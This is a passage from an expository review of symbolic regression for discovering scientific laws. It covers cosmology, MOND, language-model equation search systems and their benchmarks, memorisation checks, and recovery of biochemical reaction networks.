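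$$M \propto Y^{3/5}\,(1 - A\,c_{\text{gas}}), \qquad A = 0.4$$

where c_gas is the share of a cluster's gas that lies within half its radius. The correction reduced the scatter in predicted masses by 20 to 30%.

Wadekar and colleagues explain that the formula works because its new term gives less weight to a cluster's core. Cooling gas and the black holes in central galaxies disturb the core more than the outskirts, so the core's pressure is a noisier guide to mass. As a check, they calculated Y without the cores, and the scatter fell by roughly the same amount. Astronomers already knew that cores are noisy, so the formula used known physics to improve the mass estimate but did not reveal anything new about clusters. It is still useful because microwave surveys are usually too blurry to cut out the cores directly.

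They then tested the formula on CAMELS, a set of more than 2,000 simulations with different cosmologies and different treatments of black holes and exploding stars. It did better than the plain relation throughout, but they had to adjust A, because the best value was still 0.4 for one family of simulations and 0.8 for the other. If two clusters have the same Y but c_gas of 0.3 and 0.5, the more concentrated one is 9% lighter than the other when A is 0.4 and 21% lighter when A is 0.8. Nobody knows which simulations treat black holes correctly, so astronomers would have to measure A from real clusters.

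The same search found a formula with even less scatter, but it needs a detailed map of each cluster's dark matter and the cluster's stellar mass, which surveys measure with an uncertainty of 50% or more. Wadekar and colleagues therefore recommend the less accurate formula, which astronomers can use. A follow-up, *The SZ flux-mass (Y-M) relation at low halo masses* (2022), found that adding the ratio of stellar mass to gas mass keeps the relation close to a power law down to much lighter clusters. Both papers fitted their formulas to simulations. In the first, Wadekar and colleagues used each cluster's true three-dimensional properties. They left the harder test, using the flat projections that telescopes observe, for later work.

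### Scoring every short formula

A formula proposed as a law of nature has to meet a higher standard than one that only reproduces a program's output. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira developed exhaustive symbolic regression partly to meet that standard, because failing to find a particular law is weak evidence against it if the search may have missed it.

The program first lists the possible tree shapes. With four nodes, for example, there are 81 ways to choose how many branches leave each node, but only four make a valid tree. It then fills each shape with every allowed combination of operators, variables and constants, and merges duplicates such as θx and x/θ, which describe the same set of lines when θ is free. Finally, it fits the constants in each distinct formula, restarting from several random points so that a bad starting value does not make a good formula fit poorly.

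The program ranks the results by minimum description length. Written out in full, the length of the message in nats is

$$L = -\ln \hat{\mathcal{L}} \;+\; k \ln n \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{p} \left( \ln|\theta_i| + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln I_{ii} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \right)$$

This leaves out a small term for whole numbers that appear during simplification. The first two terms are the code lengths for the data's deviations from the formula and for the formula's tree, which has k nodes and n distinct symbols. The third is the code length for the p constants θ, where I_ii measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ_i moves away from its best value.

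A constant takes more nats to encode when the data determine it more precisely. Suppose a constant is 0.84 ± 0.006. The best step size for encoding it is about 3.5 times the uncertainty, or 0.02, so 0.84 is about 40 steps from zero. Encoding the number 40 takes ln 40 = 3.7 nats, and the sign takes another 0.7.

This score is less objective than it looks. Desmond shows that it is equivalent to a Bayesian probability with a particular prior, meaning an assumption about which formulas are plausible before seeing any data. The prior depends only on the symbols in a formula, so sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) have the same probability under it, although physicists often meet the first and almost never the second.

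The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. Theories of inflation, a burst of expansion just after the Big Bang, have only three measured numbers to match. Under the standard score, the best formula for the energy of the field φ that drives inflation was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond considers unlikely to come from any sensible theory. When his group replaced the prior with one learned from published theories of inflation, the best formula was θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²), which looks far more physically plausible. But a prior learned from existing theories also favours formulas that resemble them.

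### MOND and the galaxy data

Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter. Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983, instead changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations. Let g_bar be the acceleration that the visible matter should cause under Newton's laws, and g_obs the measured acceleration. In MOND, g_obs = g_bar when accelerations are high and g_obs = √(g_bar·g₀) when they are low, where g₀ is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. MOND does not specify the curve between these limits, and researchers have proposed several.

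In real galaxies the two accelerations follow a tight curve, the radial acceleration relation, and some researchers have presented it as a new law of nature that supports MOND. However, the formulas they fitted to the curve usually had MOND's two limits built in. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, removed this assumption. They fitted all 22.4 million formulas of up to nine nodes to 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies, and compared the best with the usual MOND formulas. Here x is g_bar in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared:

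| Formula for g_obs | Nodes | Deviations (nats) | Symbols (nats) | Constants (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84·(abs(x − 0.02)^0.38 + x), ranked 1st | 9 | −1279.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 | −1250.6 |
| (1.87^x / x)^(−0.52) + x, ranked 7th | 9 | −1250.6 | 14.5 | 7.6 | −1228.5 |
| "Simple" MOND formula: x/2 + √(x²/4 + 1.11x) | 10 | −1217.3 | 18.6 | 3.9 | −1194.8 |
| "RAR" MOND formula: x / (1 − exp(−√(x/1.13))) | 9 | −1212.8 | 16.1 | 3.9 | −1192.7 |

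(The totals are negative because the score uses probability densities, which can exceed 1. Only the differences between totals matter.)

The top formula has nine nodes drawn from five distinct symbols, which take 9 × ln 5 = 14.5 nats to encode. With its three constants, the formula takes 28.5 nats, compared with 20.0 for the RAR formula. It therefore needs 8.5 more nats (about 12 bits) for the formula but 66.3 fewer (about 96 bits) for the deviations. The net reduction of 58 nats corresponds to odds of about 10²⁵ to 1 in its favor.

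Those odds are too high to take literally. The score treats all 2,696 points as independent, but points from the same galaxy share errors, for example in the assumed mass of its stars. Desmond and colleagues acknowledge this.

The winning formula is also physically implausible. Its power term vanishes at x = 0.02, so g_obs drops to 0.017 there, compared with about 0.13 at x = 0.015 and x = 0.025. At high accelerations, the formula predicts gravity 16% weaker than Newton's law does. Desmond and colleagues think the kink at x = 0.02 appears because a short formula has no other way to bend sharply, and they expect a longer formula to smooth it out. The seventh-ranked formula has no kink, agrees with Newton's law at high accelerations, and still beats both MOND formulas by more than 30 nats.

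Most of the best formulas lack MOND's low-acceleration limit. To test whether this counts against MOND, Desmond and colleagues ran the same search on mock data generated from MOND formulas, with the same accelerations and measurement errors as the real data. One mock data set used the RAR formula. The other used the Simple formula together with the external field effect, MOND's prediction that the pull of neighbouring galaxies changes the motions inside a galaxy.

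| Data | Lead of the best formula over the RAR formula (nats) | Lead over the formula that generated the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Real galaxies | 57.9 | unknown |
| Mock data from the RAR formula | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Mock data from the Simple formula with external field effect | 53.2 | 129.8 |

The search did not return the true formula in either case. In the first, 15 other formulas had shorter descriptions, and only two of the top ten had the correct behaviour at low accelerations. In the second, the true formula has 59 nodes, so it takes 140 nats to state, and a nine-node formula scored much better. So even if MOND were true, this search would probably not find it in these data. The real galaxies also resemble the mock data with the external field effect, so the large lead over the RAR formula is no evidence against MOND.

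This undermines the claim that the galaxy data single out MOND's formulas, but it doesn't refute MOND. Desmond and colleagues conclude that the data can neither demonstrate nor rule out a law of this kind. They doubt that more measurements of the same sort would help and recommend measuring a wider range of accelerations. The existing evidence at low accelerations conflicts. The bending of light around galaxies seems to agree with MOND's square-root relation, while some small satellite galaxies suggest that g_obs levels off.

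The work showed how to judge whether a failed search is informative, by running the same search on data where the answer is known. It did not produce a new account of gravity.

### The expansion of the universe and dark energy

The same problem affects a much better established law. In the standard model of cosmology, the Friedmann equation gives the expansion rate H at redshift z, which measures how far back in time astronomers are looking:

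$$H^2 = H_0^2\left(\Omega_\Lambda + \Omega_m (1+z)^3\right)$$

Here Ω_Λ is the share of dark energy and H₀ is today's expansion rate. In the paper that introduced exhaustive search, Bartlett and colleagues fitted every formula of up to ten nodes to 32 expansion rates estimated from the ages of galaxies and, separately, to 1,590 supernovae. In each case almost 40 formulas scored better than the Friedmann equation. The best formula for the supernovae was H² = θ(1 + z)^(1+z), at odds of 136 to 1.

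This formula is not believable, because at a redshift of about 1,100, where the microwave background comes from, it makes H² more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ times today's value. The Friedmann equation gives a factor of a few hundred million. The formula wins because it is two nodes shorter and nearly matches the Friedmann equation over the redshift range of the supernovae, just as T = L + 1.00 won on a narrow range of pendulum lengths. Cosmologists trust the Friedmann equation because it follows from general relativity and also fits other kinds of data.

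Dark energy is now the most active area for applying symbolic regression to cosmological observations. Its equation of state, w, is the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, w is always −1. Most analyses that let w vary assume that it changes linearly with the cosmic scale factor a, as w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), and some that apply this assumption to data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) have found hints that w changes over time. *Evidence for dynamical dark energy from DESI-DR2 and SN data?* (2025) uses PySR to reconstruct w from DESI and supernova data without choosing its form in advance. *Data-Driven Discovery of a Simple Phantom-Crossing Dark Energy Parametrization* (2026) proposes a simple formula in which w crosses −1.

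Dropping the straight line removes one assumption, but w is much harder to determine than H. Surveys measure distances, H depends on how distance changes with redshift, and w depends on how H changes. Estimating each rate of change magnifies errors, as it did with SINDy. Two formulas can therefore fit the same distances almost equally well but imply quite different histories for dark energy. A formula for a changing w would be more convincing if the same search rarely found a changing w in mock data from a universe with a cosmological constant.

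## LLM-SR and other language models that propose equations

Exhaustive search preferred H² = θ(1 + z)^(1+z) to the Friedmann equation because its score does not reflect what cosmologists already know. Large language models have trained on textbooks and papers from most fields, and several research groups now use them to bring that knowledge into the search. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) combines a language model, which proposes the form of an equation, with an ordinary optimiser, which fits the constants. Unlike SymbolicLM, it uses general-purpose language models without further training. The tests used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

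### One round of the search

The user supplies a table of data and a short description of the system and its variables. For an oscillator, the description might ask for the acceleration in terms of time t, position x and velocity v. LLM-SR puts this into a prompt, along with the code that will score each equation and a plain linear equation as a starting point. The language model then writes four new equations, each as a short Python program. One of them might look like this:

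```python
def equation(t, x, v, params):
    driving = params[0] * np.sin(params[1] * t)
    damping = -params[2] * v**3
    restoring = -params[3] * x
    return driving + damping + restoring
```

The language model has chosen the structure and left the four constants blank. An optimiser, usually BFGS, finds the values that fit the data best. LLM-SR discards programs that crash or run too long and scores the others by their mean squared error.

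LLM-SR stores good equations in several groups, which evolve separately like PySR's populations. A program is added to the store if it beats the best score in its group. For the next prompt, LLM-SR picks a group at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short programs. Given both, the language model writes four more. If the program above were missing a term that depends on both x and v, the next round might add `- params[4]*x*v`.

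The language model takes the place of mutation and recombination in genetic programming. Unlike those operators, it tends to propose plausible changes. For example, it is much more likely to add a damping term to an oscillator equation than a logarithm of time. LLM-SR ran for about 2,500 rounds per problem, or about 10,000 equations, while the search programs it was compared with ran for more than 2 million iterations.

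Programs can also express things that are awkward to write as an expression tree. But LLM-SR's score does not penalise length. The method favours shorter programs only when choosing examples for the prompt, and it returns the best-fitting program, whereas PySR returns a Pareto front.

### Four test problems

Shojaee and colleagues wrote four new test problems so that the language models could not just repeat a known formula. Two are oscillators with invented combinations of terms, such as sin(ωt), v³, xv and x·exp(γx). In the third, the growth of *E. coli* bacteria depends on population density, nutrients, temperature and acidity, with unusual formulas for the effects of the last two. The fourth uses real measurements of aluminium under tension at several temperatures, for which no accepted formula exists.

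The table gives the errors on data outside the training range. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is as bad as always predicting the average. uDSR combines genetic programming with a neural network that proposes formulas.

| Problem | PySR | uDSR | LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 | LLM-SR with Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator 1 | 0.31 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Oscillator 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0015 | 0.00004 | 0.029 |
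| *E. coli* growth | 1.01 | 5.46 | 0.026 | 0.0037 |
| Aluminium under tension | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.052 | 0.095 |

LLM-SR consistently beat the other methods when it used GPT-3.5, but with Mixtral it did worse than PySR on the second oscillator, both inside and outside the training range. Shojaee and colleagues nevertheless say that it beat the other methods consistently with both language models.

The lead is largest on bacterial growth, and prior knowledge probably explains most of it. Standard growth models multiply together one factor for each condition, and the test problem kept this structure. A language model can start from a product of four factors, while PySR has to find the product by trial and error.

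LLM-SR's search loop matters as well as the language model's knowledge. On the second oscillator, LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 had an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ inside the training range. The error rose to 0.10 when Shojaee and colleagues removed the feedback from earlier rounds, and to 0.38 when the language model had to write the constants itself. Removing the description of the problem also raised the error considerably. All of these results come from four problems that LLM-SR's own developers designed.

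### How later systems divide the work

LaSR, presented in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024), adds a language model to genetic programming. The model describes in words the concepts that high-scoring formulas share. For pendulum data, one concept might be "the output grows with the square root of a length". These concepts form a library that guides later steps, alongside ordinary mutation and recombination. *Robust Equation Structure Learning with Adaptive Refinement* describes a related system, RESTART, whose library holds reusable pieces of code from successful corrections.

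In other systems, such as KeplerAgent, the language model only steers a program that searches for equations. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) describes another, which can run PySR with settings that a language model picks. The model examines the data, then chooses which variables and operators PySR may use, which combinations to forbid, and which formulas to start from. After each run it diagnoses the result and changes the settings, but PySR's algorithm stays the same. Scientists benefit because they can read the settings and see what the language model assumed.

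A third group of systems gives the whole analysis to an agent, a language model that can run code and act on the results. In *SR-Scientist*, Xia, Sun and Liu (2026) let the model write its own code to explore the data, submit equations for scoring, and revise them. According to *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, SRHarness from Tsinghua University gives such an agent standard tools for analysis, fitting and search. It also keeps a lasting record of every candidate formula with its evidence, and can branch, restart or stop a long search.

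These designs overlap. IGSR has a language model propose terms and then prunes those that contribute little. Neuroscientists use similar loops to write programs that describe animal behaviour.

### When the model already knows the answer

A language model given the description "the force between two masses a distance r apart" can produce Newton's law of gravitation without using the data. That is fine for a user who only wants the formula, but reproducing a known law is no evidence that the system could find an unknown one.

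On the Feynman equations, LLM-SR reached low errors in fewer than 20 rounds, and Shojaee and colleagues took the sudden drop in error as a sign that the language model was reciting equations it already knew. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026). They gave ten OpenAI models the names, units and typical ranges of the variables in each Feynman equation, but no data. A model counted as knowing an equation if at least three of its five attempts had the right form. On average the models knew 59% of the equations, and GPT-6 knew 76%.

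Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offered 239 new problems as a remedy in *LLM-SRBench*. For 111 of them, called LSR-Transform, they rearranged Feynman equations to solve for a different variable. The pendulum law, for instance, would become g = 4π²L/T². They removed problems that a language model could solve without data, but GPT-4o-mini still solved 8 of the 111 without data when they ran the benchmark.

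The other 128 problems, LSR-Synth, mix familiar terms with invented ones. In an equation for a chemical reaction that uses up substance A, −kA is a familiar term and kA²/(1 + βA⁴) is an invented one. GPT-4o generated the terms and judged whether the result was new, a numerical solver checked that the equation had a solution, and two experts checked that it was plausible. The best systems, which used small language models that are now at least two years old, solved 31.5% of LSR-Transform and 28.1% of LSR-Synth.

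Rearranging an equation is weak protection against memorization, because a model can recall the original and do the algebra. Adding invented terms works better, because the complete equation isn't in any textbook. But *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a search with no language model could fit most of these problems.

Their program is not given the variables' names. It builds a fixed library from each variable's first three powers, its sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, and a few products. With three variables, this gives 60 terms. The program starts with a plain sum of the variables, tries adding each term in turn, refits all the constants, and keeps the term that helps most. It repeats this for at most five rounds. The method resembles SINDy, except that its terms can contain their own adjustable constants.

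The table shows the percentage of LSR-Synth tasks that each method solved. A task counts as solved if the method's predictions are within 1% of the true value for more than 95% of test points from the training range.

| Method | Uses a language model | Good fit (%) | Correct structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | no | 77.7 | 19.8 |
| SR-Scientist | yes | 63.6 | 7.8 |
| LLM-SR | yes | 41.1 | 5.4 |
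| PySR | no | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| LaSR | yes | 16.0 | not given |

The team took the other methods' scores from published results, so the computing budgets differ. A language model judged the structures under rules that vary between studies. The table does not show that the fixed library is better in general. LSR-Synth equations seem to be mostly sums of terms, which suits a program that builds sums.

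The more informative comparison changed only the source of the terms. The invented equations were new but built from ordinary terms, and adding a language model's suggestions to the fixed library left the share of good fits at about 77%. Over four repeats, the language model's terms alone solved 257 of 516 cases, and the library had already solved 254 of those.

Yao, Yin and colleagues then cut the library down to powers and products. The score fell to 27.5%, and this time the language model's suggestions raised it to 58.1%. So a language model can help with SINDy's main weakness by suggesting a true term that the library lacks, although a long enough list of ordinary functions may work as well.

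SRHarness's developers used anonymity as another check. They ran it on LSR-Transform with the original descriptions, then again with the scientific context and the meanings of the variables removed. As 机器之心 reports, its recovery rate fell from 93.69% to 72.97%, or from 104 of the 111 equations to 81. SR-Scientist, running on the same DeepSeek model, fell from 62.16% to 39.64%, or from 69 to 44. These are the developers' own results. (The same laboratory also built MechBench, which tests whether agents can find the mechanism behind a formula.)

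The model may have recited some of the 23 equations that SRHarness lost without variable names, and found others by legitimate reasoning about what the variables mean. The test cannot distinguish these cases. Real research problems come with named variables, so the anonymous score probably understates how much help a scientist would get. The score with names overstates it, because the equations are already famous.

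### SciLaws-Bench: real data and altered laws

Huang and colleagues built SciLaws-Bench from current research. It contains 118 problems in six disciplines, with about 8 million data points and published formulas from 381 papers. Fourteen language models worked on each problem as agents, with a Python environment and up to 30 turns.

Every problem comes in two versions. In SciLaws-Real, the agent receives real data and must find a formula that predicts held-out data. The best published formula scores 50, and a perfect prediction scores 100. A separate validity score is the share of scientific requirements the formula meets, such as never going negative or rising with temperature. The requirements come from the source papers, and a language model checks them by running code. A formula that hides a lookup table or too many constants gets zero for validity.

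In SciLaws-Parallel, an agent has to recover an invented variant of a published law. Huang and colleagues had language models alter the published formula in a plausible way, for example by adding a term that makes earthquake shaking weaken with distance. They fitted the altered law to the real data and built a simulator from it, with realistic measurement noise. The agent starts with no data and can run ten experiments. It scores 50 for finding the published part, 75 for also finding most of the added terms, and 100 for the complete law.

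| Model | Fit to real data | Validity | Structure of the altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51 | 83 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 82 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 81 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44 | 81 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 56 | 33 |

The best models perform about as well as the published formulas, which specialists took years to develop. GPT-6's lead over GPT-5.5 is statistically clear only on the altered laws, where GPT-6 found the complete law in 42% of tasks.

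Fit was a poor predictor of validity. For each task, Huang and colleagues compared every pair of models whose formulas fitted differently. The better-fitting formula was also the more valid one 54% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. The figure rose to 66% when the difference in fit was large. Ties pull the figure towards 50%, and many pairs probably tied because most models meet about 80% of the requirements.

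For example, Qwen3.7-Max fit the data on how gold absorbs neutrons better than the other models did, but its formula included a second peak, near 47 electronvolts, that the data do not contain. It met two of the five requirements and also failed the check for hidden constants.

The reverse happened with a measure of how electric charge is spread inside the proton. The training data covered only low-energy collisions, and the test data covered higher energies. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas that fitted the training data about equally well, with errors near 0.012, but at the far end of the test range their predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. Eight of the 14 models scored zero for fit on this problem, and seven of those eight met every validity requirement. A formula can meet every listed requirement and still predict new measurements wrongly, as the pendulum formula T = L + 1.00 did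 at longer lengths.

Choosing among formulas was also a weak point. GPT-5.4-mini often tested a better formula than the one it submitted, and the average loss was 14 points on the fit scale. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost only 3 or 4 points. When GPT-5.4-mini had to pick the best of five finished formulas, 60% of its choices were worse than another candidate on fit or validity and no better on the other measure. This matters for any system that uses the same language model to propose and judge formulas.

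Huang and colleagues also checked their judges by having five experts score samples of the same answers. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The 42% figure for complete laws is approximate, because the structure scores matched exactly in only two-thirds of cases, though nearly all the rest differed by one level.

### What prior knowledge adds, and how it biases the search

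Prior knowledge gives the search a sensible place to start. The bacterial growth problem shows this best, because PySR, using the data alone, found a formula that fitted well but extrapolated badly. In the fixed-library study, the language model alone solved 50% of tasks when given the variables' names and 41% without them, a useful but modest advantage.

A language model introduces the same bias as a candidate library, but the bias is harder to see. A SINDy user can read the list of permitted terms and notice that a fraction or a sine is missing. A language model's list is implicit in its training data, so nobody can read it. LLM-SR's developers warn that the method's performance depends on that data, which may have gaps in some scientific fields.

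Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the models' prior knowledge pulls them towards familiar forms. The researchers sorted the 118 tasks by how many models could write the published formula without data. All 14 models could write 11 of the formulas, and none could write 46 of them. The models found the published part of the altered law 92% of the time on the well-known tasks and 61% on the unknown ones, but they found the complete altered law about 12 or 13% of the time in both groups. On the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, all 14 models recovered the textbook form and none found the change.

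On real data, the models beat the published formula in 12% of attempts at the well-known tasks and 36% of attempts at the unknown ones. The models may have defaulted to the published formulas on the well-known tasks, but those formulas may also be famous because they are hard to improve.

The language model in LLM-SR also labels terms in its equations as driving, damping or restoring forces, which Shojaee and colleagues consider an aid to interpretation. The labels do help a reader, but they come from the model's general knowledge of oscillators, and it could attach them just as easily to terms that fit by accident. A wrong formula with sensible labels is probably harder to catch than (1 + z)^(1+z), which looks odd to any cosmologist.

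### Exploring without a question

In all these tests, someone has already chosen the variables and told the system to look for a law. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where the models could push, throw and hold the objects or build simple instruments. The models had up to 100 turns and no task except to explore freely. Fourteen of the 15 scenes had one altered law, such as an upward force on two balls when they come close together.

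A run counted as a discovery only if another language model judged that its final report described the altered law correctly and that the recorded experiments supported the report's claims. GPT-6-Astra met both conditions in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%). The other 11 models made no discoveries.

The gap between GPT-6-Astra and the rest depends partly on the second check, which tests the evidence. Claude Opus 5 described the altered law correctly in 16.7% of its runs too, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. GPT-6-Astra's reports nearly always passed it but usually failed the check on the law itself. In one scene, GPT-6-Astra showed that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. The judge was a related OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, so a check by human experts would make the comparison more convincing.

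In another scene, a steady force drove a red ball north, and any push or throw briefly switched the force off. When the ball started moving again after a delay, GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned collision test and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue for each scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model still stopped after about 40 turns, sometimes with questions unanswered.

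## Reaction networks recovered from noisy measurements of living systems

A biologist studying a cell usually gets far fewer readings than the language models in the simulated room, which could throw a ball again whenever they wanted another. Measuring the proteins in a cell often means breaking it open, so each time point needs a fresh batch of cells, and a series may have only a dozen points. Cells in a batch also differ from one another, which adds noise, and many relevant molecules go unmeasured because there is no convenient way to detect them. Finally, the formulas for enzyme rates are fractions, and basic SINDy can only add terms together.

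### An oscillator that controls cell division

In 1991 Albert Goldbeter published a small model of the cycle that makes cells divide. It has five variables. C is the level of cyclin, a protein that builds up before division. M and MI are the active and inactive forms of an enzyme called cdc2 kinase, and X and XI are the active and inactive forms of a second enzyme, which destroys cyclin. Rao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SysBio-SR*, list its seven reactions:

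| Reaction | Rate |
|---|---|
| The cell makes cyclin | 0.025 |
| Cyclin breaks down by itself | 0.01 C |
| X destroys cyclin | 0.25 X · C/(0.02 + C) |
| Cyclin switches the kinase on (MI to M) | 3.0 · C/(0.5 + C) · MI/(0.005 + MI) |
| The kinase switches off (M to MI) | 1.5 · M/(0.005 + M) |
| The kinase switches X on (XI to X) | 1.0 M · XI/(0.005 + XI) |
| X switches off (X to XI) | 0.5 · X/(0.005 + X) |

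Cyclin activates the kinase, the kinase activates X, and X destroys the cyclin. Then both enzymes switch off and cyclin builds up again.

Five of the seven rates contain a Michaelis–Menten term, the standard rate law for enzymes:

$$v = \frac{V x}{K + x}$$

Here x is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on, V is the maximum rate, and K is the concentration that gives half that rate. The rate levels off because at high concentrations all the enzyme molecules are occupied. For the fifth reaction, the rate is 0.75 when M is 0.005, 1.36 when M is 0.05 and 1.49 when M is 0.5.

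A biologist who measures only cyclin cannot recover this model, for the same reason that SINDy fails when given only a pendulum's angle. Even if all five variables are measured, a regression cannot distinguish MI from a constant minus M, because M and MI always add up to the same total.

### How SINDy can handle a fraction

Suppose an enzyme removes a drug from the blood, and the level x changes according to dx/dt = −2x/(1 + x). A user gives SINDy a library of x, x² and x³, with exact readings at levels of 1, 3 and 9. The cubic −1.325x + 0.35x² − 0.025x³ fits all three perfectly:

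| Drug level x | True rate | Rate from the cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 9 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| 6 | −1.71 | −0.75 |
| 20 | −1.90 | −86.5 |

Adding higher powers would not solve the problem, because no finite sum of powers equals this fraction. The user could add x/(1 + x) to the library, but would need to know in advance that K is 1, because SINDy's coefficients multiply whole terms and cannot change a number inside a term.

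Implicit versions of SINDy get around this by multiplying out the fraction. Multiplying both sides of the drug equation by 1 + x and rearranging gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2x - x\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

At a level of 3, the right side is −6 + 4.5 = −1.5, which is correct. The equation is now a sum of terms with constant coefficients, so regression can find it if the library includes products of the variables with their own rates of change.

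Nobody knows in advance which terms belong in the equation. If all the terms go on one side with zero on the other, setting every coefficient to zero solves the equation perfectly but doesn't describe the drug. SINDy-PI, the extension by Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton, avoids this by putting one candidate term alone on the left, fitting it with a few of the others, and repeating this for every candidate. Two terms fit dx/dt exactly, but no short combination fits x² well, because x² is not in the true equation.

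The drawback is greater sensitivity to noise. If x is 9 and its estimated rate of change is off by 0.05, the error contributes 0.05 through dx/dt and 0.45 through x·dx/dt, so the equation is off by 0.5.

### SysBio-SR: matching curves and finding reactions

Rao and colleagues collected 198 published models of biological systems, with up to five variables each, to test whether equation discovery can recover reactions. They simulated each model and gave 11 methods one run of 512 readings, with every variable measured. The methods then had to reproduce that run and predict a second one from a different starting point. The trajectory score is the average R², with failures and negative values counted as zero.

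A separate score, F1, measures how well a method recovers the reactions themselves, for the 161 models whose rate laws are of standard types. A recovered term counts as correct if it matches a term in the published equations, meaning that it produces or consumes the right substance and follows the right kind of law, whatever its constants. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of recovered terms that are correct and the share of published terms that the method found. If a model has four terms and a method returns five, three of them correct, these shares are 3/5 and 3/4, and F1 is 0.67.

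| Method | R², same run | R², new starting point | Reaction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KineSelect | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| SISR | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SINDy-PI | 0.39 | 0.31 | not scored |
| PySR | 0.34 | 0.23 | not scored |
| LLM-SR | 0.31 | 0.22 | not scored |
| ODEFormer | 0.22 | 0.14 | not scored |
| Reactive SINDy | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| SINDy | 0.04 | 0.03 | not scored |

The three methods with a reaction score search for whole reactions, while the others search for equations one at a time. In Goldbeter's model, XI must gain whatever X loses by switching off. SINDy fits the two equations separately and can return different rates for them, which implies that switching off creates or destroys enzyme. SISR and KineSelect first choose a set of reactions, then put each reaction's rate into every equation the reaction affects.

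KineSelect, which Rao and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark, also allows fractions. It tries two preset values of K for each substance, so each fraction becomes an ordinary term with no parameters to fit inside it. This avoids implicit SINDy's noise problem, but the preset values are often poor. Only 28% of the true K values lay within a factor of two of a value KineSelect could try.

Methods that predicted well from a new starting point did not always recover the right reactions. KineSelect's predictions reached an R² of at least 0.9 on 65 of the 161 models, but its reaction score was below 0.5 on 18 of those 65. For one model, published in 2009, KineSelect and SISR both predicted the second run perfectly, but their reaction scores were 0.92 and 0.43.

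A model can predict better while identifying the reactions less accurately. With a standard rule that chooses the simplest model within 5% of the best fit, adding fractions to the search raised R² on new starting points from 0.43 to 0.60 but lowered the reaction score from 0.39 to 0.32. Rao and colleagues then wrote a selection rule that penalises fractions and Hill terms (a steeper, switch-like version of the Michaelis–Menten law), which raised the reaction score to 0.45. Applying the same rule to SISR's candidates gave a score of 0.43, so most of KineSelect's lead in finding reactions comes from how it chooses among models.

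No method did well on fractions. KineSelect scored 0.50 on simple reactions, whose rates are products of concentrations, but 0.06 on Michaelis–Menten terms and 0.03 on Hill terms. The other two methods scored zero on both kinds of fraction because they cannot represent them. Fractions may be hard to recover partly because they can look like simpler laws over part of their range. In Goldbeter's model, the rate at which the kinase switches off is within 10% of its maximum whenever M is above 0.05, so it looks constant in that range. When M is far below 0.005, the rate is nearly proportional to M. Only readings between these extremes clearly distinguish the fraction from a simpler law.

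SINDy-PI's score on new starting points fell from 0.31 to 0.09 when Rao and colleagues added noise of just 0.1% of each variable's normal variation. KineSelect's reaction score fell from 0.45 to 0.31 at 10% noise, and at 5% and above it was no better at finding reactions than SISR, which cannot represent fractions. These tests used 512 readings of every variable, far more than most experiments on cells provide. But each method was fitted to only one run, and Rao and colleagues suggest that fitting several runs from different starting points might distinguish networks that one run cannot.

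### A probability for every formula

If several formulas fit about equally well, returning only one hides the doubt. Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist to aid in the solution of challenging scientific problems*, introduced a program that assigns a probability to each formula it considers. For a formula m and data D, the probability is approximately

$$p(m \mid D) = \frac{e^{-H(m)}}{Z}, \qquad H(m) \approx -\ln \hat{\mathcal{L}} + \frac{k+1}{2}\ln N - \ln p(m)$$

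The first term of H measures how badly the formula fits the data with its best-fitting constants. The second penalises the formula for having k constants fitted to N points, and the third penalises formulas that seemed unlikely before anyone saw the data. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. H is a description length in nats, like the score that Desmond's group uses, so a formula whose H is 3 nats lower is about 20 times as probable.

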